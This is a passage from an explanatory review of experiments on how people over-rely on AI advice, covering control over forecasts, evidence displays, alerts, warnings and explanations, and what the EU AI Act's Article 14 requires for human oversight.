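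Stakes probably matter too, since aversion in the targeting study was strongest when a mistake would harm the most civilians. This comparison within one study is better evidence than a comparison between soldiers and farm analysts, who differed in almost every way. But high stakes alone don't make people sceptical. Lay participants in Holbrook and colleagues' drone simulation often followed the robot even when deciding whether to kill, though they had only a brief memory to check its answer against.

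People seem to resist advice more easily when they trust what they can see for themselves. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) showed participants simulated battlefield scenes and asked them to decide whether to shoot. In some scenes, an AI labelled the objects on the screen. The labels had no significant effect on decisions in fairly simple scenes where people felt confident in their own perception. The labels did not recommend shooting, so they may also have been easier to ignore than advice. Still, the result is consistent with the physicians' deference, since they knew nothing about a patient except the label.

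Years of experience may also have led the loan specialists to overestimate how informative their own reading was. The analysts, who were experienced too, knew from their expertise that both options were acceptable, so they had little reason to insist on either. Expertise may therefore protect people mainly against advice that is considered wrong in their field.

The physicians saw 60 outcomes, but this feedback helped them surprisingly little. Feedback can help only if people compare the right cases, and following the labels made those comparisons harder. The analysts could get no such feedback, because no later event would show that yield per hectare had been the wrong measure. An adviser's good record can also make people less watchful. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly accurate than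 when its accuracy varied.

Training in AI may explain the cadets' results, but other evidence is less encouraging. The newsletter AI-Rx describes an experiment in which 44 physicians completed 20 hours of training on how language models work and how to spot their errors. Half then received ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and they were still drawn towards the faulty answers. All 44 had the training, so the experiment can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

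When people saw the advice may have mattered more than their training. The cadets answered before they saw any advice, whereas the physicians saw the AI's label first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgement. But most of the analysts switched when the agent disagreed, even though they had already formed a view. The agent gave them a good argument for an acceptable option, and they had no fact to check it against.

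## What reduces over-reliance, and does more control help?

Giving people a say in what an adviser does may make them accept its advice more readily. So far, there is more evidence for this than for control making people more critical of advice. Still, someone who feels in charge of a decision might find it easier to reject bad advice. If so, more control over an adviser would protect people from its mistakes and make up for any control they feel they lose by taking advice.

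### Control that makes advice acceptable

The best-known experiments on this question were about people who used algorithms too little. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to predict how high school students had ranked on a maths test. In the first experiment, 288 participants saw nine facts about each of 20 students and earned up to $5 for accuracy. They could use a statistical model's forecasts, which they knew were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group had to choose between using only the model's forecasts and only their own. Participants in a second group who chose the model could change every forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and those in a third group could change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount.

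Participants chose the model considerably more often when they could change its forecasts, and they predicted more accurately as a result. In a second experiment, how much they could change the forecasts made little difference to whether they chose the model. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the result but don't insist on a lot. In a third experiment, people who could make changes were more satisfied and more likely to believe that the model was better than they were.

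People who can adjust a model's forecast by at most 10 percentiles have little power to correct its mistakes. If the model puts a student at the 60th percentile and the student was really at the 30th, a participant who suspects the error can only lower the forecast to the 50th. The limit also keeps people from making a good forecast much worse. Control therefore helped mainly by getting people to accept forecasts that were better than their own. With a bad model, the same limited control might have led them to accept worse ones.

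Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova later used the same model to test whether people correct an algorithm's errors. In the experiment, which they summarized in *Putting a Human in the Loop* on Oxford Law Blogs, 292 students chose between the model's estimates and nearly identical estimates from other people, knowing that both sources were equally accurate. They chose the model 66 percent of the time when they had to accept the estimate as it was, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it. Students who could make adjustments were also more confident in their predictions.

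But the students' adjustments made the final estimates less accurate. They adjusted estimates with large errors less often than those with small errors, and tended to change them less when they did. A human check is meant to catch large errors, but the students probably couldn't tell which estimates were badly wrong. They saw only a short profile of each person, and the model used similar facts, so both would have underestimated someone who did far better than their profile suggested. Permission to correct an adviser is useful mainly to people with evidence the adviser lacks, such as a doorkeeper who can ask to see a passport.

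In an online experiment reported in *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control* (Zysk, Markus and colleagues, 2026), 181 people rated how well three fictional applicants fitted a job, saw what they believed was an AI's rating, and then rated each applicant again. Some participants first set the AI's priorities, such as how much work experience should count, but their settings did not affect its ratings, which the researchers had written in advance. The average weight of advice was 0.30 among these participants and 0.06 among those who simply received the AI's rating.

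Two other groups had no settings to choose. The weight of advice was 0.25 among people who believed a colleague had used the AI to produce the rating, and 0.33 among those who read that an experienced colleague had verified it. Only the verified rating differed significantly from the plain one at the threshold of 0.0125, which the researchers used to account for multiple comparisons. The group with settings came close (p = 0.023) and did not differ from the two colleague groups in a direct comparison. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a colleague's check increases reliance more than personal settings do.

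If the effect of the settings is real, people gave five times as much weight to the same advice because they thought they had shaped it. The evidence is weak because each person rated only three applicants and the weights varied widely. Zysk and colleagues also didn't report how much control participants felt. They suggest that people without settings may already have felt in control because they made the final decision. The applicants also had no correct rating, so we can't tell whether the extra reliance was excessive.

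### Does feeling in control make people resist?

Chen and Zhang did ask people how much control they felt in the balloon task described earlier. In their second experiment, 43 students stopped a balloon before it burst, and the computer controlled different parts of how it started. Students rated their control at 5.1 out of 7 when they chose both which key to press and when to press it. The rating was 4.6 when the computer chose the key, 4.1 when it also chose the moment, and 3.8 when the balloon started by itself.

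Students took more risk when they felt more in control. They let the balloon grow to 22.5 pumps on average when they rated their control high and 19.8 when they rated it low, counting only balloons that didn't burst. In another experiment, which didn't measure felt control, 55 students reached 17.0 pumps when they inflated the balloon by hand and 14.8 when the computer did it.

The extra risk was probably a good idea. If a balloon is equally likely to burst at any point from the 10th to the 64th pump, the average payoff from stopping after a given number of pumps is

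average payoff = pumps × (64 − pumps) / 55

Someone who stops at 21 pumps earns 16.4 pumps' worth of money on average, compared with 18.6 for someone who stops at 32, the best point. Students in every condition seem to have stopped too early, so those who felt more in control made slightly better decisions by being bolder. With an adviser, boldness could reduce or increase reliance on advice. A doorkeeper who feels in control might overrule the program more often, or might be more willing to act on its advice when a mistake would be costly.

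It is also unclear whether feeling in control caused the bolder decisions. Students gave their ratings after each balloon, so a large payout may have made them feel in control. None of the balloon experiments measured whether people followed wrong advice. The closest evidence comes from the farming trial, where analysts who felt they owned a steered recommendation had followed the agent about as much as the others. That counts against the idea that a feeling of control protects people from over-reliance.

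People can also control whether they see advice at all. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested this with 80 people who judged whether two photographs showed the same man. An AI judged 92.5 percent of the pairs correctly. Participants saw its answer immediately for half of the pairs. For the other half, they could press a key to reveal it, which they did 27 percent of the time.

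Letting people choose whether to ask for the AI's advice made no difference to their overall accuracy. They did slightly worse when the AI was right, because they sometimes went without help they needed, and slightly but not reliably better when it was wrong. They also agreed with advice more often when they had asked for it. People seem to have asked mostly when they were unsure, so they were most exposed to the AI's errors on the pairs where they were least able to notice them.

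### Showing evidence in place of an answer

Other remedies change what people see instead of what they are allowed to do. Three teams tested such remedies and reported both how often people ended up with an AI's wrong answer and how often they rejected its right answer. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, replaced the AI's recommendation with evidence. Kokje and colleagues showed advice only after a disagreement. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, told people that the AI could be wrong. None of the teams reported how much control people felt.

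| Remedy | Compared with | Ended with the AI's wrong answer | Rejected the AI's right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for and against every option | A recommendation and the evidence for it | 53 percent, down from 74 | 24 percent, up from 18 |
| Evidence for the AI's answer, with the answer hidden | The same | 54 percent, down from 74 | 41 percent, up from 18 |
| Advice only after disagreement | Advice from the start | 38 percent, up from 28 | 4 percent, down from 6 |
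| Warning that 20 percent of advice is wrong | No warning | 13 percent, down from 29 | 7 percent, up from 5 |
| General warning, first test | No warning | 17 percent, down from 30 | 6 percent in both groups |
| General warning, second test | No warning | 32 percent, down from 35 | 5 percent, up from 3 |

The face-matching percentages were calculated from the published breakdown of decisions. For the warnings, the last column covers only samples about as hard as those the AI got wrong. The tasks differed too much to rank the remedies using the table, but it can show the drawbacks of each.

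In the experiment by Le and colleagues, 302 people judged whether 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. They saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location. The program calculated how strongly each fact supported each price:

weight of evidence for "low" = log (share of low-priced houses with the feature / share of other houses with it)

Suppose that 30 percent of low-priced houses are very old, compared with 10 percent of the others. The ratio is 3 and its logarithm is positive, so being very old is evidence for "low". If 60 percent of low-priced houses have air conditioning, compared with 90 percent of the others, the ratio is two thirds and its logarithm is negative, so air conditioning is evidence against "low". A very old house with air conditioning then has twice the initial odds of being low-priced (3 × 2/3). Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying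 the odds by each ratio, as the doorkeeper did, and it also assumes that the facts are independent.

People who saw the evidence for all three prices took no longer than those who saw a recommendation, and they judged more accurately how likely each price was. In a smaller follow-up, some participants wrote that two prices had similarly strong evidence, so they looked at the house's features again. A recommendation of "low" would have hidden this ambiguity. But showing the evidence couldn't help when the evidence was misleading. For one expensive house, the evidence favored a medium price, and everyone who saw it chose that price.

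Whether the remedy is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. The remedy reduced agreement with wrong answers by about 21 percentage points and agreement with right answers by about 7. It was worthwhile here because the AI was wrong about half of the houses. If the rates stayed the same, the gain would exceed the loss only when the AI was wrong more than about a quarter of the time. Even that estimate favors the remedy, because someone who avoids one wrong price can still choose the other wrong price. If the AI were right nine times in ten, people would probably do better with the recommendation.

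*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) tested a similar idea with 290 people and word puzzles. Participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, such as a group of related names. The AI was right 70 percent of the time. Some people saw its recommendation, some explored the evidence without a recommendation, and some worked alone. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

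People did require less evidence to report a theme when they had a recommendation, and less still when an explanation came with it. Benk and Miller measured this with the criterion from signal detection theory, which is zero for someone who leans towards neither answer and positive for someone who tends to say that no theme is present. The criterion was about 1.16 for people who worked alone, 0.19 lower with a recommendation, and 0.34 lower with a recommendation and an explanation. For a person with a moderate ability to tell real themes from false ones (a sensitivity of 1), a drop of 0.19 would mean finding 32 percent of real themes instead of 25 percent, and wrongly reporting 7 percent of absent ones instead of 5 percent.

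The researchers call this shift a hidden bias, and it did not depend on how much people knew about such puzzles. But people working alone were very reluctant to report a theme, so recommendations moved people closer to neutral. That could be an improvement, unless a false alarm is much worse than a miss, as in the researchers' example of a forensic analyst who might accuse the wrong person. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation were about as reluctant to report a theme as those who worked alone, but they took 49 seconds per puzzle, compared with 29 for people who saw only a recommendation.

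### Advice only after a disagreement

A program could also wait for the person's answer and show its advice only if the two differ. Kokje and colleagues tested this with 86 people in their last experiment and reported that participants relied less on wrong advice, accepting it in 0.9 percent of all decisions, compared with 2.1 percent when they saw the advice from the start.

This comparison leaves out some errors made when advice appeared only after a disagreement. If a person and the AI made the same mistake, no advice appeared, so the researchers did not count the error as over-reliance. They did count such shared mistakes when people saw advice from the start. When shared mistakes are counted in both cases, people ended with the AI's wrong answer in 2.8 percent of decisions when advice followed disagreement and 2.1 percent when they saw it from the start.

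Before seeing any advice, people's first answers already matched 26 percent of the AI's wrong answers. When the AI's wrong advice then contradicted people who had been right, 16 percent of them switched to the AI's answer, which brought the total to 38 percent. When people saw the advice from the start, they agreed with 28 percent of the AI's wrong answers. Contradicting people's first answers therefore seems to have misled them more often than showing them the same advice immediately. It also led them to correct more of their own mistakes, so overall accuracy was about the same, at 93.2 and 92.3 percent.

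The AI was wrong about only three pairs in each block of 40, so the figures for wrong advice come from about 258 decisions per condition. Still, they don't support the idea that an independent first answer is enough to protect people from wrong advice. A first answer gives people a view to defend, but the AI's advice also draws attention when it contradicts that view.

### Alerts instead of moves

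An alert, which marks a decision as important without recommending anything, gives people even less information than a list of evidence. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment in which about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles, played full games with and without AI help. In some games, the AI showed them the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only alerted them that the moment was critical.

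Players made better decisions at those moments when they were shown a good move or alerted that one existed, and being shown the move helped more. But after seeing a move, they made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed, whereas after an alert they played those later moves better. Strong players got more than 70 percent of the benefit of a recommended move from an alert alone. Weaker players got less, presumably because they were less able to find the move themselves.

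The researchers think that recommended moves interrupted players' thinking and reduced their effort. One participant admitted to getting lazy. Alternatively, the best move may have led to positions the player hadn't planned for and didn't understand, in which case a strong human coach's suggestion might cause the same problem. Under either explanation, the problem occurred even though the advice was good, so counting how often players followed wrong advice would not reveal it.

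For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether alerts protect people from bad advice. They probably limit the damage, because an alert at the wrong moment would waste a player's time, while following a bad recommended move could lose the game. Alerts also leave the choice with the player, which might preserve a sense of control, but the summary doesn't include a measure of it. An alert is useful only to someone who can work out the answer. A doorkeeper alerted to a visitor can ask for a passport, but someone alerted to a blurred photograph may not learn more by looking harder.

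### Warnings and explanations

Warnings are easier to add than a new display. Vicente and Matute asked people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue with dark and light cells. The patient was ill if a particular colour was in the majority. An AI labelled 60 samples and got the same ten wrong for every participant, all of them samples in which one colour narrowly outnumbered the other. Participants could check each label against the picture.

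In the first experiment, 175 students read either that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80 percent were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. The three groups misclassified 13, 20 and 29 percent of the ten samples, respectively. The researchers conclude that it is better to emphasise errors than accuracy, but the two groups given information did not differ reliably. The only significant difference was between students who read about the errors and those who read nothing, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples.

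A general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes also worked in the second experiment, with 198 people. It had almost no effect in the third, where warned participants misclassified 32 percent of the samples and unwarned ones 35 percent. The task was easy, the evidence was clear, and a group without AI misclassified only 4 percent, so most of the errors in the two groups with AI came from the AI.

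After the third experiment, 85 percent of the warned participants said they had noticed errors, and on average they put the error rate at 20 percent, close to the true 17 percent. But people can know how often an adviser is wrong without knowing which answers to reject. In this task, they could have found out by looking at the cells, but many apparently didn't look closely enough when a label was available.

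A warning may still have a delayed benefit. After the researchers switched the AI off, people who had worked with it continued to make its mistake in 15 percent of cases if they had been warned and 24 percent if they had not, compared with 6 percent for people who had never used it. The warned group no longer differed significantly from people who had never used the AI, but it didn't differ significantly from the unwarned group either, so the benefit is uncertain.

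Explanations should help people spot wrong answers, but they can also make an adviser more convincing. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues looked for both effects in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026). In their experiment, 200 people judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. About half of them also saw which features had influenced the AI. The researchers set the AI to be right half the time, so its answers alone were no better than a coin flip. On average, each person switched from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times.

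People who found the AI more transparent trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the result. Both attitudes were associated with following more wrong advice. After the statistical model accounted for these attitudes, perceived transparency was associated with following less wrong advice. In standardized units, the two indirect effects add up to 0.43 and the direct effect is −0.26, for a total of 0.17. On this account, an explanation helps people check the AI but also gives them a reason not to, and the second effect is somewhat stronger.

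However, the experiment randomized only whether people saw explanations, and explanations made the AI seem just slightly more transparent (0.19). Multiplying this by 0.17 gives an effect on following wrong advice of about 0.03, which is close to zero. The raw correlation between seeing explanations and following wrong advice was 0.1, too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 200. The experiment therefore suggests how explanations might backfire but doesn't establish that they did.

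Participants who held the AI responsible made more errors by following its advice. This result comes closest to supporting the idea that people who feel in charge resist bad advice. But participants answered the questions about responsibility after finishing the task. Someone who had switched to the AI's answer several times could reasonably say the AI was responsible, even if feeling responsible would not have stopped them from switching.

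### What European law asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education and border control. Where appropriate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, stop the system, and remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a system, particularly one that makes recommendations.

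These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

People need the authority to override an AI. Drone operators whose AI left them a single button could not have rejected a bad choice. But this authority doesn't solve the main problem in these experiments, because most participants already had it. They were free to ignore the labels on the tissue samples, the random robot in the drone task and the AI's false answers about films, but they often followed them anyway. When students used their authority to adjust a model's estimates, they made the results worse.

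Article 14's requirement to remain aware of automation bias addresses over-reliance more directly, but a reminder may not be enough to meet it. Most people in the tissue experiment knew that the AI made mistakes, and many still copied them. However, that warning was about the AI's errors, while Article 14 concerns people's own tendency to defer, which none of the experiments in this section warned them about.

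An overseer also needs some way to recognise a wrong answer. Article 14 comes closest to requiring one for systems that identify people at a distance, such as those that compare faces in a crowd with a watch list. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. This rule doesn't cover one-to-one checks like those in the face-matching experiment. Where it does apply, two people who have both seen the AI's answer first may repeat the same error, so the second check adds most if the second person judges the faces before seeing that answer.

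Vicente and Matute point out that current legislation doesn't define adequate supervision or the skills overseers need. An organisation could test its own overseers by mixing cases with known answers into their work and counting how many of the AI's errors they catch. It would also have to count the correct recommendations they reject, because someone who rejects every recommendation would catch every error.
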